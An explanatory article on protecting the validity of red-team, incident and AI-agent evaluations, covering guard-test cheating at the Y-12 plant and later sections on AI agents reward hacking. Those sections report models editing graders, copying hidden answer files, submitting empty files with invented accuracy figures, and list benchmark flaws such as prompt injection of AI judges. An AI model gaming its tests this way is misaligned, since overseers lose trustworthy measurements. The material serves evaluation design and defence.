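# Keeping red-team and incident exercises valid when participants can alter the test environment

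## What a staged exercise measures and what a changed environment does to it

A red-team exercise is a staged attack that tests how well a building, an organisation or a computer system is defended. An incident exercise stages an emergency, such as a fire, an earthquake or a leak of customer data, to test the response. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now run a related test, in which they put an AI model in a staged situation and record what it does. All three are exercises, run to measure a response or to train it.

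The test environment of an exercise is everything the organisers want to keep as designed while it runs: the places, equipment, software, rules, information given to each side, and scoring. The scenario is the planned situation and events that participants face in that environment. The baseline is the record of the environment that the organisers approved before the start. A result is informative about the defence only if the participants faced the environment described in the baseline. Often they did not, or nobody can be sure they did, because guards, managers, hired testers and, more recently, AI agents have access to things they are supposed to leave alone.

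### Four kinds of exercise and who does what in them

In a live mock attack on a guarded site, such as a nuclear weapons plant, a team with laser-fitted rifles tries to reach a target inside while the guards on shift try to stop it. The U.S. Department of Energy (1999) wrote a protocol for such attacks on its own facilities. The attackers are the red team and the guards are the blue team. A test director has overall authority, and controllers enforce the safety rules and keep planned events on schedule. These few people run the exercise and know its plan, and are called the control team (white team or white cell in older texts). Evaluators judge the guards. The exercise can't be prepared without trusted agents, members of the tested organisation who learn the plan and must keep it secret.

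The department's inspectors choose the target, supply the attackers and judge the exercise. But the inspected site normally supplies the test director and the senior controller, because outsiders do not know the site well enough to plan in detail, and the inspectors only assign a counterpart to each. The site being tested can therefore influence much of the test environment.

In a covert cyber red-team test, hired hackers might try to reach a bank's payment system while the bank's security staff believe the attack is real. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) contains the rules for such tests. The blue team is everyone at the bank and its suppliers outside the control team, and it doesn't know about the test. An outside firm, the threat intelligence provider, researches which real attackers might target the bank and how they would work. The red team builds its attacks on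 that research and tries to capture "flags", objectives that the control team sets for each system. A test manager from the public authority follows the whole test and can declare it invalid. The attacks run on live production systems, so ordinary maintenance can change the environment during the test.

Incident exercises range from discussions to full deployments. *Continuum of Exercises*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), classes tabletops as discussion-based exercises and drills as operations-based ones. In a tabletop, hospital managers might talk through a power failure. A drill tests one operation in one organisation; CalHospitalPrepare, a Californian resource for hospital emergency planners, gives the example of a fire department practising decontamination. In larger exercises, according to FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, controllers use a Master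 Scenario Events List to keep participants within set boundaries. In an exercise plan from the earthquake-drill campaign ShakeOut, simulators play outsiders such as reporters or next of kin, and evaluators document performance against agreed targets. A tabletop's environment is mostly the organisers' story, so a facilitator can change it with one careless sentence.

An AI agent is a model that acts through software tools. In an agent evaluation, a developer might give the agent a simulated company network and ask it to break in. The harness is the software that gives the model its task, tools and limits and collects its output, and the grader is the program or person that scores what happened. The model is the participant, and the staff who wrote the scenario and set up the harness are the control team. Code therefore does much of what controllers and evaluators do at a guarded site, and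 an agent that can run commands may be able to reach that code.

### Internal, construct and external validity

Validity is how well evidence, such as an exercise result, supports a claim. The vocabulary comes from research on teaching. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (Campbell and Stanley, 1963) distinguished internal validity, which is whether the treatment made a difference in the experiment at hand, from external validity, which is how far the effect carries over to other people, settings, treatments and measures.

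Construct validity, which Cook and Campbell added to the scheme in 1979, is how well a researcher's general terms, such as "unemployed" or "intelligence", describe the particular people and behavior studied. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) apply it to the people, setting, treatment and outcome in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*. They also insist that validity is a property of claims, never of methods. The same altered exercise run can therefore make one claim invalid and leave another valid.

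Changes in how an exercise is scored threaten its internal validity. If a site stages the same mock attack before and after retraining its guards, but the attackers wear more sensitive laser sensors the second time, the guards will score more hits whether or not they learned anything. Campbell and Stanley called this threat instrumentation, and they included changes in human scorers as well as changes in calibration. For essays, they suggested shuffling the before and after batches together and grading them without knowing which came first. The same precaution would work equally well for recordings of exercises.

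Construct validity suffers when a site moves its best people into the tested shift. The exercise may measure that hand-picked team accurately, but the site presents the result as the performance of an ordinary night shift. The U.S. Department of Energy forbids this substitution, and it also forbids hiding weaker guards in posts they do not normally hold. Changing the grader can also weaken the construct validity of an AI evaluation. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) separates three things that people lump together as an agent's "success": whether it handled the task, whether it respected the policy it was under, and whether its decision to commit to an action was right. A single grader may track one of these well and another poorly. If a developer changes graders between two model versions, the score can change even though the agents behaved alike.

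For external validity, the department wants mock attacks to take place where a real battle would happen, because mock facilities do not normally give an adequate indication of how guards would perform at their posts. Suppose that managers clear the parked lorries from the approach road on the morning of the test. The right shift is on duty, the test is scored properly, and the guards win. That result does not establish whether they would win on any other day, with the lorries back.

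Many mock attacks and AI evaluations test one group and produce one score, with no comparison. Campbell and Stanley called this design the one-shot case study and thought it almost worthless for showing causes. It can support a claim about a level of performance ("this shift stops this attack"), and such a claim depends on construct and external validity. That may be why *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, treats construct validity as the foundational criterion, whereas Campbell and Stanley gave that place to internal validity.

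These terms have also shifted in meaning in AI papers. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) uses internal validity to mean whether a benchmark score reflects the capability behind it, which Shadish and colleagues would call construct validity. The paper gives the example of a token budget, a cap on how much text an agent may process, that stops the agent too early. If the benchmark is supposed to measure a general capacity for cyberattacks, the cap threatens internal validity in the paper's sense. If it is supposed to measure only one model with one budget, the score is sound and the doubt is about external validity, even though the environment is the same.

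*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of evidence about AI systems escaping human control, has a scoring rubric whose best mark requires a precise definition of what is being measured and some treatment of rival explanations, such as memorisation or plain obedience to instructions. An altered environment is another rival explanation. But a test can lack construct validity even when its environment stays intact and it runs exactly as designed. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis of 194,955 public benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight or self-replication.

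### Who makes a change, and who approved it

Some parts of an exercise are artificial from the start. The U.S. Department of Energy, for example, spares its mock attackers long overland marches and lets them simulate explosives, and it asks that such artificialities be as neutral as possible in their effect on the guards and the attackers. These artificialities are part of the baseline, and a change is a departure from that baseline. What matters most about a change is who made it and whether somebody with authority over the exercise approved and recorded it. A change that nobody with that authority approved and recorded is unauthorised.

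| Who makes the change | Approved and recorded | Unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | The red team attacks a system outside the agreed scope after the control team and test manager consent | The red team attacks the same system without asking |
| Organiser | Controllers give a stuck red team access to the next system and log it | Site managers put stronger guards into the tested shift |
| Accident | A radio fails; the controllers note the time and decide to go on | A laser sensor loses sensitivity and nobody notices |

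Both participant cases involve the same keystrokes. Under the ECB rules, the control team lead and the test manager decide whether to depart from the scope, and contracts should forbid the red team from adding systems on its own authority.

An approved change can still affect what an exercise shows. The logged help in the organiser row, called a leg-up, is a legitimate way to test the later stages of an attack, but after it nobody can claim that the attackers got through unaided. Organisers can also approve so many changes that the exercise no longer tests much of what it was meant to, as critics said of Millennium Challenge 2002, a large US military war game. A record of the changes lets organisers correct their claims about the result. The table omits intent because it makes no difference to the number, and the ECB allows a test manager to invalidate a test that someone compromised either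 on purpose or through gross negligence.

Shadish and colleagues ask three questions about any threat to validity, which can be used to judge a particular change to the environment: how would it work in this case, is it plausible rather than merely possible, and does it push in the same direction as the result? For example, if a guard shift had reinforcements and still lost, the reinforcements cannot explain the loss, and the shift is, if anything, weaker than its score suggests.

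### Leakage and tampering

Leakage occurs when test information reaches participants who should not have it, while the test environment stays the same. If a guard learns the hour of a mock attack, the fences, sensors and scoring still match the baseline, but the exercise no longer measures how guards respond to a surprise. Leakage was suspected in mock attacks at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee in 2003. Tampering is altering the environment, the equipment or the scoring so that the result changes. It is leakage when an AI model has met the test questions in its training data, and tampering when an agent edits the grader's files during the run.

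Tampering and leaks call for different checks and remedies. An auditor who compares every file and sensor with the baseline may catch tampering, but the same comparison finds nothing after a leak. Under the Energy Department's protocol, guards who spot the attackers scouting beforehand must still begin the test in their normal positions and at their normal readiness, but the rule cannot remove what they have learned. The ECB lists foul play and lost secrecy as separate grounds for invalidating a test.

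### Why training tolerates what measurement cannot

When a test manager invalidates a test under the ECB framework, the bank may continue the test to learn from it. But the bank loses the test attestation, the authority's written confirmation that the test met the required conditions.

This is sensible, because the two purposes need different things from the same event. Training has worked if the participants met a problem, tried something and do better next time. A controller who stops the action, points out a mistake and reruns the last ten minutes has probably helped. In a measurement, the same intervention spoils the score, which then partly reflects the controller's actions. The Energy Department makes a similar distinction within its testing. Inspectors may interrupt and redirect a limited test of one skill or procedure, whereas a major test leaves the two sides considerable free play.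 Both kinds of test produce data, so an interruption can be acceptable even in a measurement. It does less harm when the question is whether a guard can operate a radio than when the question is which side would have won.

A tip-off can also limit what an exercise teaches. Guards who beat an attack because of a tip-off, without realizing that was the reason, may come away convinced that their usual patrols are enough.

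### The arithmetic of bias

How far altered runs distort a result depends on how many there are and how different they are. Let p be the true success rate, the rate in the environment as designed. Let q be the share of runs that somebody or something altered, and p′ the success rate in those runs. The reported rate is then

R = (1 − q)p + qp′

and the error, R − p, is q(p′ − p).

Suppose an AI agent succeeds in 40% of runs when the environment is intact and 95% when it has been altered, and one run in five is altered. Out of 100 runs, the 80 intact ones yield 32 successes and the 20 altered ones yield 19, so the published success rate would be 51% instead of the true 40%. Alterations can also make the published rate too low. If they cut success to 10%, it would be 34%.

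More runs do not remove the bias from altered runs. On a rate of 51%, the sampling error falls from about 5 percentage points with 100 runs to half a point with 10,000, but the estimate still converges on the wrong number. Knowing q is not enough either. If an auditor establishes that a fifth of the runs were altered but does not know p′, a reported 51% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 64%.

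The formula counts each run equally as a success or a failure and assumes that an alteration in one run does not affect the others. Its most doubtful assumption is that alteration is random, so that the altered runs would otherwise also have succeeded 40% of the time. An agent that tampers only when it is stuck breaks this assumption. If all 20 altered runs would otherwise have failed, the 80 intact runs contain all 40 honest successes, the altered runs add 19, and the reported rate is 59%. Excluding the altered runs still gives 40 successes in 80 runs, or 50%, which is above the true rate of 40%.

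A site that stages a single mock attack can't estimate a share, because q for that one run is either 0 or 1. If somebody altered the run, the whole result comes from the altered environment. The U.S. Department of Energy draws no win-or-lose conclusion from any single test and prefers to look for trends across a series of tests with different shifts. A series protects well against luck, but if the same managers strengthen every shift before every test, the results will show a steady trend that misrepresents how the shifts normally perform.

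## Listing the people who could alter an exercise

Before an exercise begins, the organiser can write down what each person or group can access, what they would gain from a good result, and what trace an alteration would leave. For example, managers can strengthen every shift before every test because they control the roster. They want their guards to win, and an altered roster looks much like an ordinary one.

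### Access, incentive and trace

The easiest way to build the list is to go through the parts of the test environment one at a time and ask who could change or reveal each one. An organisation chart is a poor starting point because it leaves out people like the technician who charges the radios and the clerk who prints the scenario. The access column should record what each person is able to do, even if the rules forbid it. For example, a guard isn't allowed to cover his laser sensor, but he is able to because he wears it throughout the exercise.

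The gain might be money, a promotion, or avoiding a retest. The list should also include people who gain from a bad result, such as a red team that builds its reputation by finding weaknesses or a manager who wants a bigger budget. People whose incentive column is blank should stay on the list, because they can still reveal a scenario by accident, for example by leaving a copy on a printer.

In the trace column, the organiser notes what evidence would remain the next day and who would check it. A changed roster can be compared with last month's, but the only evidence of a spoken hint is what people remember. If someone has access and a motive but would leave no trace, the organiser has to either remove the access or start keeping a record. That is one reason to write the list early, and another is that an organiser who starts only after a surprising result will probably look only at the people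 he already suspects.

### The mock attacks of June 2003

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. Its guards worked for a private company, Wackenhut. *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), a report by the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General, gives the fullest account of how people could alter tests of the guards there.

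A live mock attack at Y-12 cost between $50,000 and $85,000, so the site simulated most attacks on a computer and staged a few live to check the predictions. On 26 June 2003 it staged four to collect realistic data for its security plan. The simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of them, but the guards won all four. The Y-12 site manager, a federal official, became suspicious, opened an inquiry and later asked the inspector general for help.

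The inspectors found that two people on the guards' side had watched simulations of all four scenarios the day before. When the inspectors watched the same simulations, they saw that certain events would reveal which scenario the attackers were starting. A supervisor who recognised those events could send guards to the right building before the attackers got there. The two viewers denied that the simulations had affected what they did or what they told others, and the inspectors never showed otherwise. The inspectors concluded that nobody should rely on the results because the viewing could have affected the outcome. That is enough reason not to rely on a measurement, even without proof of cheating.

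Others at the site also knew things they shouldn't have. The order of the targets was secret, but witnesses said that after the first attack, the order of the remaining three spread among the lower ranks.

Associated Press' *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills* reports Wackenhut's defence. Jean Burleson, a senior vice president, said that the two supervisors were filling in for absent colleagues, who had gone over the same material with other supervisors two weeks earlier. If so, the two had not sought a special advantage, but more people on the tested side had seen the scenarios than the two the inspectors identified. The site manager told the inspectors that guards had taken part in computer simulations for years, and that the problem was showing them the exact scenarios for the next day's test. The inspectors also heard conflicting accounts of who had authorised the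 viewing.

### What witnesses said about earlier tests

During the inquiry, current and former guards told the inspectors about similar practices going back to the mid-1980s, under several contractors. Wackenhut took over only in January 2000, so it can't be responsible for all of them.

Some of the alleged practices involved leaking attack plans to the guards. Witnesses said that managers told guards in advance which building and wall the attackers would hit, what they were after and whether they would stage a diversion. Before one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001, guards reportedly learned the building, the target, the exact number of attackers and the location of the diversion, and had about three weeks to work out a special plan. Managers also reportedly assigned a guard to follow the attackers and watch where they went as they toured the site to prepare.

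The witnesses also described tampering. They said guards took the batteries out of their laser sensors, put them in backwards, or covered the sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline, which let them keep shooting however many times they were hit. Managers replaced less prepared guards with their best ones. They also armed the staff who normally covered for colleagues at medical appointments or physical training and kept them on stand-by, which could add six or seven responders to the shift's normal number.

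Witnesses also described trucks and other obstacles placed where guards could hide behind them and shoot. This depended on a leak, since only someone who knew the plan of attack would know where to put the trucks. Training that concentrated on the building about to be attacked also depended on a leak, as did spoken plans that departed from the site's established tactics. Keeping the plan secret would have prevented all three. It therefore helps to note in the access column what each piece of information would allow its holder to do.

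The traces of tampering varied a great deal. Anyone could have photographed the trucks, but a guard could wipe Vaseline off a sensor before anyone inspected it. In 2000 the site bought new laser equipment that produced enough data to reconstruct each participant's movements and reveal some kinds of tampering. Nobody reconstructed those movements for either of the two tests the inspectors reviewed. A trace is useful only if somebody is assigned to check it, so the list needs to name that person as well as the type of record.

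### How far to trust the testimony

The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, but only "several" of them described a pattern of improper conduct. The Associated Press instead attributed this testimony to more than 30 officers. None of the witnesses had documents, and the inspectors found none that supported or refuted their accounts.

Two Wackenhut employees whom witnesses had implicated denied ever passing on secret test information. They said the company trained guards at the site's most vulnerable points, where the tests also took place, so a guard who didn't know this might think someone had leaked the plan. This could reasonably explain why the training matched the test, but not how guards could have known the number of attackers or the location of a diversion, if they did know.

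People on the company's side partly confirmed two of the allegations. One of the two employees said he knew that guards had tampered with the laser equipment years before, and that corrective action followed when someone was caught. A Wackenhut official had also acknowledged to a senior Department of Energy official that the company had used stand-by personnel in past tests. The department's Office of Inspector General found the testimony as a whole "credible and compelling", partly because of the jobs the witnesses held. At least the tampering and the use of stand-by personnel probably took place, but nobody knows how often or in which tests, so nobody can work out what the old results should have been.

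### Why the contractor had both access and a motive

Wackenhut helped plan the tests in detail and then supplied the guards who took them. Some of its employees therefore knew the scenarios through their normal work, and only their discretion kept them from telling the colleagues who were about to be tested.

The company also had money at stake. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Contracts at the Oak Ridge Reservation* (2006), the department tried to get bidders to leave profit out of their hourly rates and earn it through an award fee, which depended on how officials judged their performance. In 2005 the fee available for guarding all the Oak Ridge sites was $8.9 million. The inspectors estimated that Wackenhut might make another $1.8 million in profit at Y-12 that year, because hourly rates that already covered its fixed costs still applied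 as overtime grew. The report doesn't describe any bonus for winning a mock attack. The fee rewarded guarding as a whole, so the company had a real but indirect financial motive to win a particular test.

The penalty for the 2003 incident seems to have been small. The Associated Press reported that Wackenhut received $2.2 million in award fees and a rating of "outstanding" for the period through July 2003, which included the June test. Glenn Adler of the Service Employees International Union testified at a House Committee on Government Reform hearing (*DOE/ESE Security*, 2006) that the incident cost the company about $200,000, less than a tenth of the $2.3 million it still received. His union represents security officers and was campaigning for tougher treatment of contractors, so he was not a neutral witness.

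Guards had their own reasons to want to win. Ronald Timm, a security consultant who had worked with the department, told the news agency that most guard forces hate to lose and that a loss counts against them. An organiser who considers only the contractor's fee would miss this motive.

### The snapshot and the inspector's recommendations

Wackenhut managers told the department that they had dealt with the stand-by problem after learning of it in late 2000 or 2001. One of their new procedures was a "snapshot", in which someone records where the guards are at a given moment. The exercise starts with those guards in those places, and anyone not on duty at that moment can't join in.

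The snapshot takes little effort and is easy to check. It works best when the guards' managers can't predict when it will be taken, because a manager who knows the time can put stronger guards on duty beforehand, and the snapshot will then record a stronger shift than usual. It also doesn't address leaked plans or covered sensors.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General made five recommendations. Four went to the federal managers at Y-12 and Oak Ridge:

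- act to keep future tests honest and realistic;
- find out whether the findings undermined earlier analyses of the guard force;
- take the findings into account when setting Wackenhut's fee;
- consider whether one contractor should both plan the tests and take part in them, and add safeguards against advance information.

The fifth recommendation asked the department's oversight office to protect tests at Y-12 and at other sites. The recommendation about earlier analyses is easy to overlook, but it matters because the June test was supposed to supply data for the site's security plan. An invalid result can mislead planners long after the exercise is over.

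The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that runs the weapons sites, agreed with the findings and listed corrective actions. But a statement to the Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations (2004) at a congressional hearing that March included the complaint that no Y-12 witness had acknowledged the findings in prepared testimony or described a response to them. It is hard to tell how much changed afterwards. In *Cheating on Security Tests at Y-12 is Nothing New*, the watchdog group POGO reported an anonymous claim that guards still got advance notice of tests after 2004, but it had not been able to verify the claim.

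### The test key of 2012

In July 2012 three anti-nuclear protesters cut through the fences at Y-12 and reached the building that holds its bomb-grade uranium. The Department of Energy's Office of Health, Safety and Security sent a team to inspect the guard force, which included giving the guards a written knowledge test. At about 11 p.m. on 29 August, the night before the guards were due to take the test, an inspector found a copy of it, with the answers, in the patrol vehicle of the guard official escorting him.

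The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) describes how questions for a security test at Y-12 leaked. The inspecting office had encrypted its first e-mail and sent it only to trusted agents at the plant's operating company, B&W, and at the local federal office, asking whether the questions were accurate for Y-12. B&W forwarded the e-mail to a manager at WSI Oak Ridge, the renamed local Wackenhut guard company, although the manager was not a trusted agent. The manager sent it to two officers, one of whom returned comments.

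By the following day, staff were circulating the test as study material. The officer who had commented on it mentioned revised "job knowledge questions" at a daily meeting and e-mailed them to the shift captains so they could prepare their guards. At least two captains forwarded them, and a lieutenant made copies for the guards. According to Oak Ridge Today, a local news site, the header read "Y-12 Protective Force Test Key".

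The company denied any intent to cheat and said a supervisor had mistaken the questions for a study guide (Huotari, 2012, *No intentional wrongdoing in Y-12 test question distribution, WSI Oak Ridge says*). Some of the evidence fits this. The first e-mail gave no instructions for protecting the test, and the department's order on trusted agents did not mention written knowledge tests. A B&W official also volunteered to investigators that he had handled test questions the same way at another site, so he probably didn't think of it as cheating. Two government officials told the Center for Public Integrity that the other site was Pantex, the weapons assembly plant in Texas. B&W later asked the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General to make clear that he had shared questions with guard managers for checking, and had not routinely given them to guards.

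Other evidence is harder to reconcile with an innocent mistake. The supervisors said they had not noticed the header, but the inspector general did not believe them. The officer's e-mail to the captains also warned that it would be a bad idea for a guard "to have these in hand during an audit". He said he had meant only that the material was for people who needed to know it. The papers the company later handed over included a version of the e-mail without those words. The officer said he had deleted them, changed his mind, and then accidentally printed the wrong version. The company fired him. The inspectors could not decide whether he had made a clerical error or attempted a cover-up, but the Center for Public Integrity wrote as if he had removed the words to mislead investigators.

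The contractor had access to the test because federal staff did not review it themselves. The federal security official at Y-12 who received the test said it was not his role to comment on it, and the inspecting office said that federal officials at the sites often lacked the detailed knowledge to do so. The contractor therefore reviewed questions about its own performance. NNSA rejected the inspector general's view that weak federal oversight had contributed, and blamed the contractor for abusing a trusted agent's position. Both explanations can be true, because the B&W official should not have passed the test on, but he would not have had it if a federal official had been able to review it.

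The test produced no false scores because the inspector happened to look inside the vehicle beforehand. Huotari reported that federal officials had to suspend the test, rewrite the materials and choose new guards to question.

### Tests of the energy secretary's bodyguards

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Mismanagement of the Department of Energy's Executive Protection Operations* (2013) describes a case in which the person who administered a test also altered it. In fiscal years 2011 and 2012, an evaluator tested how the small unit of agents that protects the US energy secretary would respond to an emergency alarm. The evaluator and the unit both belonged to the Office of Health, Safety and Security, the same office whose test had leaked at Y-12.

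The agents were not supposed to know about the tests in advance. The unit's managers told them the day before, and in 2011 held a "pretest" to help them pass. The managers said they had misread the no-notice rule and thought of the tests as training. The inspector general accepted this and called the compromise "inadvertent".

The evaluator's conduct is harder to explain. In 2012 two agents admitted that they did not know all the security room procedures. They told the inspectors that the evaluator then coached them or supplied answers, and gave them a draft of the procedures. The evaluator called this guidance. When one agent gave a wrong answer about how to react to an alarm, the evaluator recorded an appropriate one. The evaluator also recorded that the agents had walked through the corridors and offices to show how they would use cover, but both the agents and the evaluator told the inspectors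 that this had not happened. The evaluator said that visitors had been nearby. The record of the 2011 test described one agent directing another, but the inspectors determined that only one agent had taken part.

The inspector general could not establish why the evaluator had reported these things, and identified no fee or other reward for the evaluator. An organiser who listed only people with an obvious motive would have left out the evaluator, who recorded the scores. The Center for Public Integrity wrote of a "culture of fudging test results", which goes further than the evidence from one small unit.

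### Telling cheating from careless handling

The remedy depends on whether somebody cheated or was careless. Clear labels, explicit instructions and a shorter list of recipients will prevent many careless leaks. They won't stop someone who wants to cheat, so the organiser has to remove that person's access or keep a record that the person cannot edit.

One way to judge intent is to ask how well an innocent explanation fits what people did. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for smearing Vaseline on a laser sensor, so if the witnesses were right, those guards were cheating. The advance notice to the bodyguards looks like carelessness, since the managers admitted it and had an ordinary explanation. The invented walkthrough might have been sloppy record-keeping, but it does not look like a misread rule. In the 2012 leak at Y-12, the first few people to forward the test may well have been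 careless, but the officer who warned about audits probably understood that guards shouldn't have it. The viewing of the simulations in 2003 could have been careless or deliberate. Guards had long taken part in simulations, which makes carelessness plausible, but the inspectors never published details of who arranged the viewing.

### The list for Y-12

The table below applies the method to the June 2003 test. It lists what each group could have done, including actions that witnesses alleged only about earlier tests, so an entry is not an accusation. The inspectors said little about the simulation staff, the attackers and the controllers, so those rows are based mainly on what people in such jobs can normally do. The contractor's managers would have needed the closest attention, because they could reach almost everything, their company's fee depended on its performance, and they could have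 spoken privately to a supervisor without leaving a record.

| Person or group | What they could reach | What they gained from a good result | What trace an alteration would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards on shift | Their own laser sensors and batteries; talk about the order of targets | No mark against them for losing | Equipment data for some kinds of tampering, if somebody analysed it; perhaps nothing for tape or mud removed afterwards |
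| Guard supervisors | Simulations of all four scenarios; orders to the guards during the attack | Credit for the win | A log of who opened the simulations, if the site kept one; radio recordings, if any |
| Contractor's managers | Test plans, rosters, stand-by staff, training, parked trucks | A better case for the award fee and for keeping the contract | Rosters and training schedules that differ from normal weeks; photographs of trucks; nothing for a spoken hint |
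| Staff who ran the simulations | The scenarios and the predicted outcomes | No known gain | Access logs; written permission for a viewing, if anybody gave it in writing |
| Federal site managers | Approval of the test; their view of the contractor's performance | Evidence that their site was secure | Letters, approvals and fee evaluations |
| Mock attackers | Their own route, timing and effort; what they gave away on the site tour | Probably none, since a win for the guards was a loss for them | Differences between the planned and actual attack |
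| Controllers and evaluators | Start times, rulings on hits, the written result | Depends on who employed them | Their notes, compared with sensor data and participants' accounts |

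## Allowing for AI agents that alter their own tests

When the exercise is an AI evaluation, the organiser's list of who could alter it has to include the agent under test. A guard at Y-12 could tape over his own laser sensor, but he could not easily reach the notes in which the evaluators recorded who won. An AI agent often has easy access to the equivalent records. The agent needs a computer to work on and the grader needs the files the agent produces, so the simplest arrangement is to run both on one machine. They may share a file system, which lets the agent open or edit the grader's files, or even a process (a single running program with its own memory). If they run on separate machines, a network may still connect them, because the agent has to download software.

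The agent's incentive comes from its training. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes any behaviour that earned a high score more likely. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward, so the training reinforced the copying. A model can therefore bring to an evaluation habits that nobody meant to teach it.

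Actions are easier to trace in AI evaluations than in mock attacks because a harness can log every command. Evaluators therefore usually have the kind of evidence that the Y-12 inspectors lacked, but the log has to be kept where the agent cannot access it.

### Four things an agent may do

An agent may change the grader. If its task is to make a program run faster, it can leave the program unchanged and tamper with how the test measures speed.

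An agent may also read hidden answers. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a run in which o3, an OpenAI model, had to pick certain entries out of a large log. The honest method took about eight steps. The model instead found the grader's file of ready-made answers and copied them, which took two steps. This is leakage, so only a record of the files the agent opened would reveal it.

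Sometimes the agent leaves the environment as designed and exploits a badly specified task. In another of Thaman's runs, the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to build a small prediction program and report its accuracy. The visible check tested only whether a program file existed and the numbers were in the right format, so the model submitted an empty file and made up plausible numbers.

Finally, an agent may leave the test environment and reach the internet or other computers. This does not necessarily change the score, but the agent can then look up answers, find help or reach the grader by another route. It can also harm people who never agreed to take part.

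### How often models take the shortcut

A model is reward hacking when it gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Thaman built the benchmark to measure how often this happens when an honest solution exists. The tasks resemble ordinary programming work: cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up code and reconstructing records. Models worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no network and a limit of 15 minutes per task. Their instructions did not mention evaluation or monitoring. The grader recomputed the answers outside the sandbox, and Thaman used a separate set of rules to search the logs for exploits. Thaman reports adding no special weaknesses and following the common practice of keeping grading material in folders the agent can read.

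The 13 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Their exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These rates are shares of all scored attempts, so they combine how often a model found a shortcut with how often it used one it had found. OpenAI's o3 exploited the test in 11.8% of attempts, but its success rate of 87.9%, the second highest, would not by itself have given any reason for suspicion.

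Training seems to matter a great deal. DeepSeek-V3 has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but was then trained with much less reinforcement learning, and its rate was 0.6%. The two models' later training also differs in other ways, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference in rates.

Models also exploit shortcuts more often when tasks are harder. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks that offered the same shortcuts but needed more honest work, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. R1-Zero reached 22.3%, and the two models that had scored zero reached 1.8% and 1.2%. Those last two increases are too small to mean much individually, but a rise across all the models is unlikely to be chance. When Thaman joined tasks into chains, exploits jumped at a length of five, the first length at which the agent had to produce something it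 could not check for itself. A model that exploits nothing on an easy test may therefore still do so on a hard one, and altered runs are unlikely to be a random sample of all runs.

Thaman then hardened the environment by protecting the grading files, restricting what agents could read, checking each step and randomising intermediate outputs. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. This is encouraging, but it applies only to the exploits that these models attempted. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and they had no network access, so the tests could not show whether they would leave the environment. The samples were small (40 task instances and 35 chains per model), and the rules can recognise only known kinds of exploit. A manual check found three false alarms among 50 flagged runs and no missed exploits among 50 unflagged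 runs.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had earlier seen o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet hack more than 30% of runs in its evaluations, compared with 11.8% and 3.9% respectively in Thaman's. To know q, the share of altered runs, an organiser will have to measure it on the test they plan to use.

### An audit of existing benchmarks

Wang, Li and colleagues asked how easily an agent could score well on existing benchmarks without doing the work in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026). They built BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent through a three-stage audit. The agent first works out how the benchmark scores a run and where the grader handles material that a tested model controls. It then searches for flaws, and finally writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point. The exploit may use only information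 and actions available to a model during a real evaluation. If it earns a high score without solving any tasks, that result is easier to verify than a list of suspected weaknesses.

The team applied the tool to ten popular benchmarks covering software engineering, web navigation, desktop computing and command-line work. The tool produced a working exploit for each and a near-perfect score on nine, without solving any tasks. It also recorded 219 separate flaws, which fall into the eight classes in the table. The last column relates each class to the four things an agent may do.

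| Class of flaw | What is wrong | What it mainly allows |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | Agent and grader share an environment | Changing the grader |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solutions | Reading hidden answers |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs code that the agent supplies | Changing the grader |
| Prompt injection of an AI judge | Text in the agent's output can sway the model that marks it | Changing the grader's verdict |
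| Weak string matching | The right keywords earn credit | Exploiting a badly specified task |
| Gaps in the evaluation logic | The grader checks something easier than the task | Exploiting a badly specified task |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader accepts results that the agent can influence | Changing the grader's evidence |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task needs | Leaving the environment |

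Wang and colleagues turned the classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers, which serves the same purpose for AI agents as the access column does for people. Six of the seven groups of questions cover isolation, input handling, AI judges, scoring, evaluation logic and sandbox permissions. The seventh covers attacking the benchmark before its release.

The audit shows that the exploits exist but doesn't measure how often models use them. BenchJack was looking for ways to cheat, whereas an ordinary agent tries to do the task and may never find the flaw. Some of the 219 flaws are also harmless by themselves. Unneeded internet access, for instance, doesn't distort a score if nothing useful is online. Still, at least one model has benefited from a benchmark flaw. IQuest-Coder-V1's developers claimed 81.4% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench, but the model had copied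 about a quarter of its correct answers from the recorded history of the code. Without those answers the score would be about 61%, though the model might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

The team also had BenchJack alternate between attacking benchmarks and repairing them. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, the share of tasks it could hack fell from nearly 100% to under 10%. It fully patched two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, within three rounds. But "fully patched" means that BenchJack found no more ways to hack the benchmark, and another attacker might still find one.

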